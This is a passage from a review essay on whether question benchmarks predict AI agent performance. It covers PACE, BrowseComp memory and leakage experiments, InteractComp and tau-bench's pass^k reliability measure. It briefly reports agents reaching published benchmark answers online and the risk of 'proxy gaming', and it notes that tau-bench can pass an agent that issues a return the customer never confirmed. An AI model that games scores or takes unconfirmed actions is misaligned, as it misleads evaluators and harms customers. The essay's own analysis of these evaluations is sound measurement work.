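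Top scores now leave even less variation to predict. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, the top three models scored between 96.2% and 97.0% on 1 September 2026, and Vals AI has now archived the benchmark. A regression fitted to models scoring in the 70s would have to extrapolate by about 20 points to predict these scores. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow for new models that differ from the original 14, and recommend refreshing the set periodically.

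### Predicting without covering

PACE often selects items that have little to do with the work that the target requires. Of the 100 items it selects for SWE-bench Verified, 34 come from VisualWebBench, which tests understanding of web pages from images, and 29 come from VisualPuzzles, although the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified contain only text. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models already handle direct code editing, so visual questions still separate strong models from weaker ones, but code-editing questions no longer do.

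The paper lists error recovery among the abilities that all four targets require, but at most three of the 100 items for any target test it, and none of the 100 for SWT-bench do. Those few items come from benchmarks of debugging and programming exercises, in which the model never has to repair damage it caused itself.

PACE's method of selection also doesn't require an item to make sense as a test of the target. It measures relevance by the size of a correlation and ignores the sign, so an item can qualify even if better agents get it wrong more often. The number of items also makes little difference. With 25 items instead of 100, the average error is 4.02 points and the rank correlation is 0.83, slightly higher than before. If the items measured many separate skills, removing three quarters of them should make the predictions noticeably worse. PACE probably relies mainly on a broad difference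 in ability between models, which many sets of questions can detect.

This is acceptable for prediction as long as the correlations it relies on hold. But a developer who trains a model on visual puzzles could raise its predicted score without making it better at fixing bugs, a risk the paper calls "proxy gaming". Improving the model's error recovery could also raise its agent score without changing the prediction.

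The choice of targets also limits what we can learn about agents from PACE. GAIA is scored on answers, so predicting it from questions means predicting one question benchmark from others. PACE's prediction error is also largest for GAIA. The other three targets are coding benchmarks that involve write actions, and PACE's success on them is good evidence that questions can predict performance when agents change things. However, the agents edit a test copy of the code, where a bad edit is usually easy to reverse. None of the four targets has a customer who replies during the task, or a company policy that limits what the agent may do. An airline could reasonably use PACE to choose a model for its programmers, but it would learn much less about which model should handle bookings.

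### Turning agent situations into questions

Questions taken from agents' work might predict agents' scores better than visual puzzles predict bug fixing. The multiple-choice benchmark *AgentVQA* provides some evidence, because its scores have been compared with those from SpatialWorld, an interactive benchmark in which agents act in simulated environments. Across 12 models, scores on the 200 spatial planning questions had a rank correlation of 0.895 with scores on SpatialWorld's physical tasks.

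With so few models, the interval is wide, from about 0.65 to 0.97, but even the lower end is a substantial correlation. Scores on AgentVQA's other four areas, such as web navigation and games, matched SpatialWorld scores less closely. The 0.895 correlation therefore suggests that questions about spatial planning can rank models in much the same order as interactive spatial tasks, but not that AgentVQA as a whole can replace interactive testing. Models' strengths also vary by area. GPT-5.6 Sol leads on web navigation with 47.0%, Qwen3.7 Flash leads on first-person video with 72.5%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash leads on the other three.

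Some of AgentVQA's questions depend on what happened earlier in a task. When its creators removed the record of previous actions from questions in two web-navigation datasets, the average accuracy of five models fell by about ten points. A single answer can therefore show that a model has kept track of a sequence of steps, even if the model did not take those steps itself.

But the multiple-choice format excludes many ordinary situations in which more than one action would work. In one draft question, the agent has to delete a Lyft account from a phone. The intended answer is to open the Lyft app directly, but opening the list of apps first would also work. Annotators removed or repaired such questions because each question needs exactly one correct answer. Only about 22% of the candidate questions passed all the checks, though the checks also removed wrong annotations and easy questions.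 Real agents constantly face choices like the Lyft one, and part of their skill is continuing sensibly from whichever option they took.

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to "base" models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. A base model can't run as an agent, but its developers want to know early whether it will become a good one. Qin and colleagues converted records of successful work into almost 6,000 questions. In a typical question, the model reads the first part of a run and either chooses the best plan for the next step or writes the next command. Scores on these questions correlated strongly with the same models' scores as agents on SWE-bench Verified once they were finished.

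Part of this agreement may come from shared material, because some of the coding questions use problems from SWE-bench Lite, which was drawn from the same collection as SWE-bench Verified. But scores on APTBench's web research questions also correlated strongly with SWE-bench Verified scores, even though the two tests have little in common on the surface. This suggests that the questions measure a general ability to plan and to follow a long record.

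### Weak and negative correlations

Qin and colleagues created APTBench because familiar benchmarks had predicted agent scores so poorly. They compared base models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and short programming exercises, including MMLU and GSM8K, with the finished models' scores on agent benchmarks. These were SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, which tests how well agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, and two parts of the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench. Most of the correlations were weak, and most were negative, meaning that higher scores on the familiar tests tended to go with lower agent scores.

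The narrow range of the scores is one reason to doubt this. Six of the models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU but differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. When a study includes only models with similar scores on one test, the correlation with any other test shrinks. If the correlation across all models is $r$, and the study's models have only a fraction $k$ of the full spread in question scores, the expected correlation is

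$$r' = \frac{rk}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2k^2}}$$

provided that the relationship is linear and equally noisy throughout. A correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.55 when the spread is halved and to 0.32 when it is quartered. The same test that easily separates a weak model from a strong one can be nearly useless for choosing between two strong ones.

A narrow range of scores only shrinks a correlation towards zero, but chance can make it negative in a small sample. Qin and colleagues name 12 models, and some scores are missing. If the true correlation were 0.3, a sample of 12 would often produce values anywhere from −0.3 to 0.7. The many negative values also come from the same few models, so they aren't independent evidence.

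The comparison also sets the question scores of base models against the agent scores of finished models, which have had much more training. Developers teach models to use tools mostly after the base stage, and some put much more effort into it than others. The base version of GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K, while those of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 scored above 92, yet the finished versions of all three did about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. Giving the finished models both tests would answer a different question and probably show a closer connection. APTBench's own questions correlated strongly with agent scores despite the same gap in training, which makes the result more impressive. But that comparison left out several models whose base versions were not public, so the contrast between the old questions and the new ones comes partly from using different sets of models.

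*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) allows a fairer comparison. It reports scores for ten finished models on seven benchmarks, including BrowseComp, the tool-assisted benchmark of questions about hard-to-find facts, and MathHay, which tests mathematical reasoning over long texts. The following rank correlations come from the published scores, with each agent given only the tools for the benchmark it was taking.

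| | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench | tau2-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| MathHay | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

With ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. BrowseComp's correlations with both computing benchmarks exceed that threshold. This is perhaps the most direct evidence for answer-scored agent tests, since agents that were good at finding obscure facts also tended to be good at fixing bugs and working at a command line. MathHay's scores did not help predict scores on any of the three benchmarks, although both MathHay and long agent runs require a model to reason over a lot of text.

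The correlation of 0.05 between BrowseComp and tau2-bench would be a serious problem for BrowseComp if it were reliable, because tau2-bench is the closest of these benchmarks to the airline job. But Li and colleagues used only 50 tau2-bench tasks, and nine of the ten models scored between 46% and 63%. The standard error on 50 tasks is about seven points at those success rates, so much of the ranking could be due to chance. Leaving out just one model, GPT-OSS-120B, which came last on BrowseComp and first on tau2-bench, raises the correlation to 0.47. We can't tell from these data whether scores on browsing questions predict performance in customer service moderately well or not at all.

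AgentVQA also reports a low correlation, only 0.59, between its results and those of GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The paper takes this as a sign that conventional benchmarks don't reliably predict agentic competence. But neither test lets a model act on anything. They also differ in that AgentVQA depends heavily on seeing things correctly, while GPQA-Diamond has no images. In a sample of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors on AgentVQA's web questions, 78% came from failing to locate the right part of the screen. The low correlation is good evidence that question benchmarks differ, which is a reason to choose the questions carefully. To show that GPQA-Diamond fails to predict interactive performance, someone would have to compare it with an interactive benchmark such as SpatialWorld.

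### One ability or several

Almost any good set of questions would predict agent skill if that skill were general ability applied to a new kind of task, but even excellent questions might not predict it if it were a separate ability. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities with factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of hidden variables that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together.

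Zhu used a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The main analysis covers 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks resemble paid work or require an agent to use tools over several steps: GDPval, Terminal-Bench, tau2-bench and a banking test from the same family. Zhu calls these the economic benchmarks. The other eight include tests of academic knowledge, scientific coding and instruction following.

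Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds in advance, then ran a structural test and a predictive test. The structural test compares the strength of each dimension in the data with what random data of the same shape would produce. The strongest dimension measured 9.53 out of a possible 12, on a scale where 1 is the variation of a single benchmark. The second measured 0.91, well below the 1.57 that random data could reach. By this rule, there is only one dimension, and the economic benchmarks don't measure a separate ability.

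In the predictive test, Zhu withheld one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. The simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the differences between models, and a three-dimensional description explained 81%. The improvement is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero, so the average does seem to leave out some useful information. The advantage appeared with linear regression, which fitted best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees.

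These two results conflict less than they seem to. The structural test detects only dimensions that account for a lot of shared variation, but weaker patterns can still measurably improve predictions. Zhu concludes that anyone who says a benchmark is valid should specify which kind of test it passed. The extra dimensions also improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average than for the agent benchmarks, so the information missing from the single average isn't specifically about agent skill.

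The 77% is weaker support for replacing agent tests with questions than it may appear, because the 11 predictors always included the other three economic benchmarks. For instance, the GDPval predictions may depend largely on Terminal-Bench scores. A better test would withhold all four economic benchmarks at once and predict them from the remaining eight. Zhu points this out but did not run that test.

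Comparing models released at different times also inflates these correlations. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will usually rank a 2026 model above a 2024 one. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the main dimension. Removing the effect of date reduced that dimension's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the interval around this drop includes zero. A company usually chooses between models released within a few months of each other, so a correlation across several generations of models will tend to overstate how much question scores can help it choose.

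Differences between tasks also matter more when comparing models released around the same time. In *The OpenHands Index*, about three months after the index launched, Michelini and Neubig reported that models had similar scores on SWE-bench, but that Claude was far ahead at writing software tests and GPT led on gathering information, which the index measures with GAIA. A company that used GAIA scores to choose an agent for writing tests would have picked GPT over Claude.

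In an exploratory analysis, Zhu also set the number of dimensions to three. After adjustment for release date, the four economic benchmarks grouped together, though tau2-bench had the weakest link to the group and the banking test's link was only slightly stronger. Tau2-bench was also the only one of the four for which the gain from extra dimensions was not clearly above zero, and it stood apart in a separate analysis of similarity between benchmarks. Li and colleagues' small sample showed a similar tendency. Dealing with a customer under a policy may depend on something that neither coding benchmarks nor question benchmarks measure, but neither dataset is strong enough to establish this.

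Most of the disagreement between these studies therefore comes from differences in the models, questions and target benchmarks they used. Correlations are high when the models vary widely in ability and researchers choose questions to suit the target benchmark, as in PACE and AgentVQA's spatial questions. They are low when the models have nearly equal scores, when the questions are old ones that every strong model can answer, or when the target benchmark has so few tasks that its own ranking is unreliable. The evidence that questions predict agent performance is fairly good for coding. For work with customers and policies, there is little evidence either way.

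### What a correlation between models leaves out

Even a perfect correlation across models doesn't show how often any of them fails. Suppose three booking agents score 60%, 70% and 80% on a question benchmark, and cancel the wrong ticket 30, 20 and 10 times in every 10,000 bookings. The correlation between question scores and mistakes is −1. It would still be −1 if they made 300, 200 and 100 mistakes, because multiplying every mistake count by ten leaves the correlation unchanged. An airline could use the question scores to choose among the agents, but not to decide whether any of them was safe to use.

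A regression such as PACE's predicts agents' scores as well as their ranking, but an average error of 3.8 percentage points is equivalent to 38 tasks in every 1,000. An airline that can tolerate one wrong cancellation per 1,000 bookings would need a prediction dozens of times more precise. PACE's regression would also have to be trained on data about wrong cancellations, which none of its targets contains.

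The same model can also score very differently when it is given more tools. Li and colleagues tested each model twice, first with only the tools for the task at hand and then with the tools for every task in the study. GPT-5 scored 64% on MathHay both times, but its tau2-bench score fell from 60% to 32%. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 61% to 24% on MathHay but only from 50% to 46% on tau2-bench. If an airline had used MathHay to check whether giving GPT-5 more tools was safe, it would have seen no problem, even as the model's success with customers fell by almost half.

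Finally, a comparison of average scores cannot show which tasks an agent fails. An airline's booking agent might fail 5% of bookings roughly at random. A second agent might fail only when the last seat sells during the transaction, which happens in 5% of bookings, and each time charge the customer before giving up. Both have the same success rate, and they could have the same GAIA score. The airline could fix the second agent's problem by reserving the seat before taking payment, but only after seeing the agent fail in that situation.

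## Experiments that remove the tools or the evidence

Correlations compare agents with one another. To find out whether a particular agent reached its answers by doing the work, researchers take away either its tools or the documents that contain the answer. Many of these experiments use BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions on subjects including entertainment, science, history, politics and geography. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the benchmark's creators confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could not solve the questions.

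One question asks for a 1990s television series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, another who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and a third whose father spent over thirty years in law enforcement. An agent could search for actors who fit each description and look for a series they have in common, or it could think of a likely series and check the cast. A correct answer earns the same score either way, but the second method depends on already knowing a lot about 1990s television.

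Controlled experiments are hard to run on the live web because its content keeps changing, so *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed library of 100,195 documents for 830 of the questions. Each question has about six documents that support the answer and about 76 that look relevant but don't help. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when given all the supporting documents. When it had to search for them, it answered 14.6% correctly with a basic keyword search tool and 35.4% with a better one. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in finding the documents, which is what a test of browsing should measure.

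The score also depends on the search tool, which is part of the harness. GPT-5's score rose from 55.9% to 70.1% when Chen and colleagues replaced its search tool with a better one, and it made slightly fewer searches. If two agents take BrowseComp with different search engines, the comparison is partly between the engines.

### Answering without tools

*LiveBrowseComp* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest set of experiments. The researchers first removed every tool and asked six models to answer from memory, which gives a closed-book score. They used four benchmarks, including BrowseComp and GAIA, and gave each model four attempts at every question. A question counted as solved if any attempt was right. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%. The highest on BrowseComp was 44.5%, by MiniMax M2.5.

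These figures count a question as solved if any of four attempts is correct, so they can be higher than single-attempt scores. A model that solves 44.5% of questions this way could average anywhere from 11% to 44.5% on a single attempt, depending on how consistently it gets the same questions right. The instructions also told the models to make their best educated guess, but the answers are usually too specific to guess without some relevant knowledge.

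In a separate test that gave the model only one turn, *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp questions without retrieving anything. Open models built on the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averaged 1.5%. A correct answer to the same question can therefore be good evidence that one model searched but weak evidence that another did.

Models that score similarly with tools can differ widely in how much they can answer without them. With tools, MiniMax M2.5 solved 73.0% of BrowseComp questions in at least one of four attempts, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 69.8%. Without tools, MiniMax solved 44.5% and DeepSeek solved 20.4%, so tools added 28.5 points for MiniMax and 49.4 for DeepSeek. A high closed-book score doesn't prove that a model relies on memory when it has tools, because it might still find the same answers by searching.

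### Searching a library without the answers

For the second experiment, Fan and colleagues used the BrowseComp-Plus library and removed every document that supported a correct answer. The search tool still worked, but the agents could find only irrelevant or misleading documents.

All six models did worse than they had with no tools, and their average score fell from 26.1% to 6.2%, again counting the best of four attempts. MiniMax M2.5, which had done best from memory, solved 8.0%, and Kimi-K2.6 solved 2.3%. Fan and colleagues argue that the agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses and go wrong when they find no confirmation. On this view, a sound agent would keep a plausible answer after an unhelpful search.

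The instructions may account for some of the fall. The closed-book prompt told models to commit to their best answer, while the default prompt for search runs told them to cross-check credible sources and avoid unsupported speculation. A model that followed both prompts would offer a guess in the closed-book run and might abandon the same guess in the search run. In many jobs, abandoning it would be right. An airline, for example, would not want its agent to quote a remembered fare after failing to find it in the fare rules. The experiment would have been more informative if the researchers had asked for a best guess at the end of each failed search.

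The result also suggests that agents use the documents they find, even when they could recall the answer. Removing the documents would have made little difference if agents relied on memory alone, but it eliminated most of the answers that the models could give from memory. An agent that thinks of the right television series and then confirms its cast has searched less than the question-writer intended, but it has still found and read evidence.

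### Where the search queries come from

The third experiment left the evidence in place and examined the trajectories. Fan and colleagues traced where the key information in each search query had first appeared. If it came from a retrieved document, the agent was following a lead. If it first appeared in the model's own reasoning, they classed the query as originating with the model. More than half of every model's queries originated with the model, and the share rose above 60% late in the runs.

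They also measured how often agents used a document that supported the answer after retrieving it. The evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds in between 24.7% of cases (GLM-5.1) and 32.2% (DeepSeek v3.2).

The second finding is more worrying because an agent that retrieves the right page and ignores it is searching badly, although some of these pages may have repeated what it already knew. The first finding is harder to interpret because a good researcher also searches for things they haven't yet seen in any document. Suppose an agent reads that an actor grew up in Nashville and left a series in 1994, infers which series it was, and searches for its name. The name first appears in the agent's reasoning, but the agent inferred it from the retrieved page, so counting queries in this way doesn't separate recall from inference.

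### Questions about the last 90 days

To prevent models from answering from memory, Fan and colleagues created a benchmark, also called LiveBrowseComp, with 335 questions written by people. Each question depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before they built the benchmark. They drew on databases of news, films, video games, sports matches, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities, and left out famous events, which models can absorb within days through updates. Reviewers discarded a question if older sources were enough to answer it, if it had more than one valid answer, or if any of three people could solve it within 30 minutes.

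One question describes a security flaw disclosed in 2026 and asks for the year of a second flaw, in an email marketing tool, whose severity score is 0.7 points higher. The answer is 2020, but finding it depends on information from 2026.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, the 11 models tested scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper describes the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but the scores in its table give drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points, averaging about 29. The following table covers the six models from the earlier experiments. The closed-book column counts the best of four attempts on BrowseComp-Plus, and the other scores are averages over four attempts.

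| Model | Closed-book | BrowseComp with tools | LiveBrowseComp with tools | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |

Fan and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of memory, and they have a good reason to rule out harder questions as the cause. A separate group of people, using only web search, solved 30% of a sample of BrowseComp questions and 31% of a sample from the new benchmark, and took about as long on both.

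But MiniMax M2.5's score fell only two points more than GLM 5.0's, even though it could answer about twice as many questions from memory. If memory were the whole explanation, the difference should have been much larger.

Results for a small model are even harder to explain by memory. Pang and colleagues trained a search agent, Glasseeker-9B, that scored 61.6% on BrowseComp and 31.3% on LiveBrowseComp. They don't report its score without tools, but the larger open models they tested that way averaged 1.5%. If Glasseeker-9B is similar, remembered answers can explain very little of its 30-point drop.

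Its training may explain more. The model it started from, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 18.3% on BrowseComp and 17.0% on LiveBrowseComp, though the two figures may come from different set-ups. Training on synthetic search questions therefore seems to have added about 43 points on BrowseComp and 14 on LiveBrowseComp. Agents may be improving faster at BrowseComp's style of question than at finding things out. Recent and obscure facts may also be harder for agents to find for reasons that don't affect people in the same way.

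The claim that old rankings "no longer reliably predict performance" is too strong. The reported rank correlation with BrowseComp was 0.87 for its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH, and 0.74 for LiveBrowseComp. With 11 models, a difference of that size could easily be chance. The published scores give a correlation of 0.77 for LiveBrowseComp, and most of the disagreement comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which ranked last on BrowseComp and sixth on LiveBrowseComp. Without that model, the correlation is 0.92. A company that chose a search agent by its BrowseComp score would usually have chosen well, but it would have expected far too many correct answers on recent events.

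### Whether using memory is a fault

Someone who asks a research assistant a question usually wants a correct answer and doesn't mind how much of it the assistant already knew. Human experts also start from what they know and then check it, which is faster than starting from nothing. On this view, memory is part of an agent's capability, and there is no reason to design benchmarks that exclude it.

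This is a reasonable defence of BrowseComp as a test of research on settled facts. The defence is weaker when people treat the score as a measure of searching, or expect it to predict performance on tasks that depend on facts a model can't have memorised, such as changing flight bookings. Memory also makes progress hard to interpret, because a new model can score higher than its predecessor by knowing more, even if it searches no better. Publishing the closed-book score beside the ordinary one would help readers judge how much of the result could have come from memory, and it costs very little to measure.

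Fresh questions are a more thorough remedy, but a temporary one. A fact that was 90 days old in spring 2026 may well be in the training data of a model released at the end of the year. Writing replacements by hand is expensive, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates the job. One agent collects recent facts from the web and drafts a question, another rejects facts that are unreliable or too well known, and a third looks for shortcuts to the answer. The first version has 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese, with answers based on information from 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2% with tools and 9.0% without.

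Automation lowers the quality of the questions. When people checked 400 of them, 87.8% passed every check, so about one in eight had some fault, such as an ambiguity or an incorrect piece of evidence. These faults matter more as agents improve, because an agent can't reliably score above the share of questions with correct answers.

Both new benchmarks still compare a short answer with a reference answer. They fix a weakness in the questions without changing the scoring rule, which shows that answer scoring never had to depend on memory. Like GAIA, they are read-only.

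### Answers published online

An agent can also get credit for work it didn't do if it finds a benchmark's answers on the web. Wang and colleagues consider BrowseComp compromised because its answers have leaked into public data. Pang and colleagues examined the trajectories of five open search agents and flagged runs in which the agent had reached published benchmark material. They then blocked access to such material and compared scores with and without that access.

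| Agent | Runs flagged | Score before blocking | Score after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 70.2% | 69.6% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 68.6% | 65.9% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 63.4% | 58.3% |

Four of the five agents lost less than three points, and the order of the agents stayed the same. The losses were small partly because the agents could often solve the affected questions anyway. Apodex-mini was right on 81.0% of its flagged runs before the block and on 76.2% of the same questions afterwards. But Agents-A1 fell from 91.6% to 46.5% on its flagged runs, which accounts for nearly all of its five-point loss. Pang and colleagues were comparing these agents with one of their own, and an audit can miss affected runs. Even so, published answers are unlikely to explain most of what these agents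 can do.

Developers have made similar corrections to their own results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lowered the model's BrowseComp score from 83.97% to 83.73% after an improved check found three more questions with unintended solutions. For a version that used several agents together, the check flagged 11 questions. When Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, eight of the 11 answers were still correct, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, correcting three more cases lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. These corrections cover only the cases that earlier filtering missed, so they don't measure how often the model found published answers in total.

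For a strong model, memory therefore looks like a larger problem than leaked answers. GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp from memory, whereas the largest drop in the audit was about five points. Leaked answers can also become a memory problem later, because answers on the web today may be in the next model's training data.

### Questions that require asking the user

Memory and leaked answers make a correct answer weaker evidence than it appears. Benchmark designers can strengthen that evidence by choosing questions that an agent can answer only if it does something besides searching. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 210 questions that are ambiguous until the agent asks the user for more information.

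Each question describes a little-known target using only features that it shares with something more famous. One question describes a sport in which two teams take turns on offence and defence, players hit a projectile at over 100 miles an hour, and opponents try to intercept it in the air. The answer is Hornussen, a Swiss sport in which players strike a puck with a long rod and defenders block it with wooden boards, but most people would think of baseball. The agent doesn't receive the details that distinguish the two sports, but a simulated user has them. In each of up to ten rounds, the agent may search the web, ask the user a yes-or-no question, or give its final answer.

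GPT-5 scored highest of the 17 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, with 13.7%. When Deng and colleagues gave models the hidden details from the start, GPT-5 scored 67.9% and OpenAI o3 scored 71.5%, so both could answer most of the questions once they had the information. Search alone raised GPT-5's score only from 7.6% to 9.5%. When GPT-5 could ask questions but not search, it scored 25.2%, nearly twice the 13.7% it scored when it could do both, apparently because having a search tool discouraged it from asking.

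The researchers then required models to ask a minimum number of questions before answering. On a sample of 50 questions, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 14% in its shortest ordinary runs to 40%, which suggests that it could ask useful questions but usually didn't. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less, from between 4% and 8% to at most 18%, and GPT-4o-mini didn't improve. GPT-5's gain of 13 correct answers is too large to dismiss as chance, but 50 questions are too few for a precise estimate.

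InteractComp's scores reveal a failure to interact, even though its answers are only a word or two long. An airline could use the same design to test whether an agent asks which flight a customer means by "the later one", as long as the correct answer depends on the customer's reply.

BrowseComp scores seem to be a poor guide to this skill. Over the 15 months that Deng and colleagues studied, the best BrowseComp scores rose from about 10% to 70%, while successive models stayed between about 6% and 14% on InteractComp. The selection of questions somewhat exaggerates the contrast. The researchers revised any question that at least two of three test models, including GPT-5, could answer without interacting, which put those models at a disadvantage. The comparison also ends before the models of 2026, some of which may have learned to ask.

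### Completing a task and knowing the environment

The experiments so far all start with a correct answer and examine how the agent got it. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) instead had agents act first and then questioned them about the environment. Their method, Task2Quiz, uses 30 text games in which an agent walks between rooms, opens containers, and finds keys for locked doors. The agents attempted 224 tasks, which involved write actions such as unlocking a chest. They then took a quiz, drawn from 1,967 questions, about where objects were, how the rooms connected, which key fitted which lock, and what was open or locked.

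| Model | Tasks completed | Quiz questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% |

The model that completed the most tasks scored lowest on the quiz, and the one that completed the fewest scored highest. An airline that chose between these four by quizzing them about its booking system could choose the agent least able to change a booking. Four models are far too few to establish a negative relationship, but they show that a good quiz score doesn't guarantee successful action. Quiz scores and task success also diverged within a single model. GLM-4.6 completed every task on easy games, but as the games became larger, its success rate fell sharply while its quiz score stayed fairly stable.

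The quiz may overstate how well weak agents do. If an agent never had the chance to observe a fact, for example because it never entered the kitchen, the correct response is that it can't know the answer. This is fair to each agent, but agents with different trajectories are graded against different answer keys. Qwen3-32B may have scored well partly because it saw less and so could correctly decline to answer more often. Comparing the models only on facts that all of them had observed would show whether this happened.

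The results also show that a check of the final state can miss gaps in what an agent knows about its environment. GPT-5.1 completed more than two thirds of its tasks but answered only half of the quiz correctly. It did worst on questions about properties such as whether a container was locked, which an agent often learns only by trying to open it. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents explore too little because developers train them to finish tasks in few steps. An agent that knows only what its current task required may struggle when the next one takes it somewhere else. A short quiz after the run would reveal such gaps, at least in games as simple as these, where a program can work out every correct answer.

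## Tests in environments that agents can change

Task2Quiz let agents act first and then asked them questions. Most interactive benchmarks instead score how the agent changed its environment. One of the most widely used is tau-bench, from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. Its two original settings are a shop and an airline. The airline agent does much the same job as the one that rebooks customers from Tuesday to Thursday.

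### A customer, a policy and a database

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent a database it can read and change, a written company policy, and a customer to talk to. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The database for the airline tasks holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent's tools enforce some rules, for example by returning an error if a payment method isn't in the customer's profile. Other rules appear only in the policy, and the agent has to apply them itself. In one task, a customer asks to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel the booking and make a new one.

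In one task from the shop, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know how much each would save. To pass, the agent must mention both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64, and return the water bottle without changing anything else in the database.

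Tau-bench's score is the product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1. The first is whether the final database matches the required one. The second scores answers, by checking whether the agent's messages contain the required facts. A question benchmark could show a model the same order and policy and ask for the two amounts, which would test much of the reasoning but not whether the model can carry out the return.

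This kind of scoring works only if each task has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues ran every shop task more than 40 times and checked those that their trial agent rarely or never passed for ambiguous customer instructions. They also acknowledge that an agent can pass even if it breaks the policy, for example by issuing a return that the customer never confirmed.

### Succeeding every time

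An airline receives the same kinds of request thousands of times, so it needs to know whether an agent that succeeds once will succeed again. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task. Programming benchmarks often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If an agent passes $c$ out of $n$ runs of a task, the estimates for that task are

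$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and the benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose two agents attempt four booking tasks, eight times each. Agent A passes three of the tasks every time and always fails the fourth. Agent B passes each task six times. For agent B, pass^4 is $\binom{6}{4}/\binom{8}{4} = 15/70$, or about 21%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because it fails each task only twice, so any four of the eight runs include a success.

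| | Average success | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Agent B | 75% | 21% | 100% |

A programmer who can test four drafts and keep the one that works should choose agent B. The airline should choose agent A and send the fourth kind of booking to its staff, because agent B might fail on any booking.

GPT-4o passed about 61% of the shop tasks on average in 2024, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If its chance of passing had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been $0.61^8$, or about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have handled a fair number of tasks reliably and others erratically. An agent can also have similar averages on two kinds of work but be less reliable on one of them. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about the same average success on airline tasks as on tasks in a new telephone-company setting, but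 its pass^k fell faster on the telephone-company tasks as k increased.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes tau-bench as well suited to measuring reliability, partly because comparing databases leaves no room for subjective judgement. Comparing short answers, such as GAIA's, doesn't require subjective judgement either. Running GAIA eight times and reporting pass^8 would show how consistently an agent finds the answer.

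### When the customer has to act too

The main addition in tau2-bench is a telephone company whose customers have to carry out some of the steps themselves. The agent can enable roaming on the company's side, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. The simulated customer therefore has 30 tools for operating a simulated phone. Barres and colleagues selected 114 tasks from 2,285 possible ones, which a program created by combining small faults.

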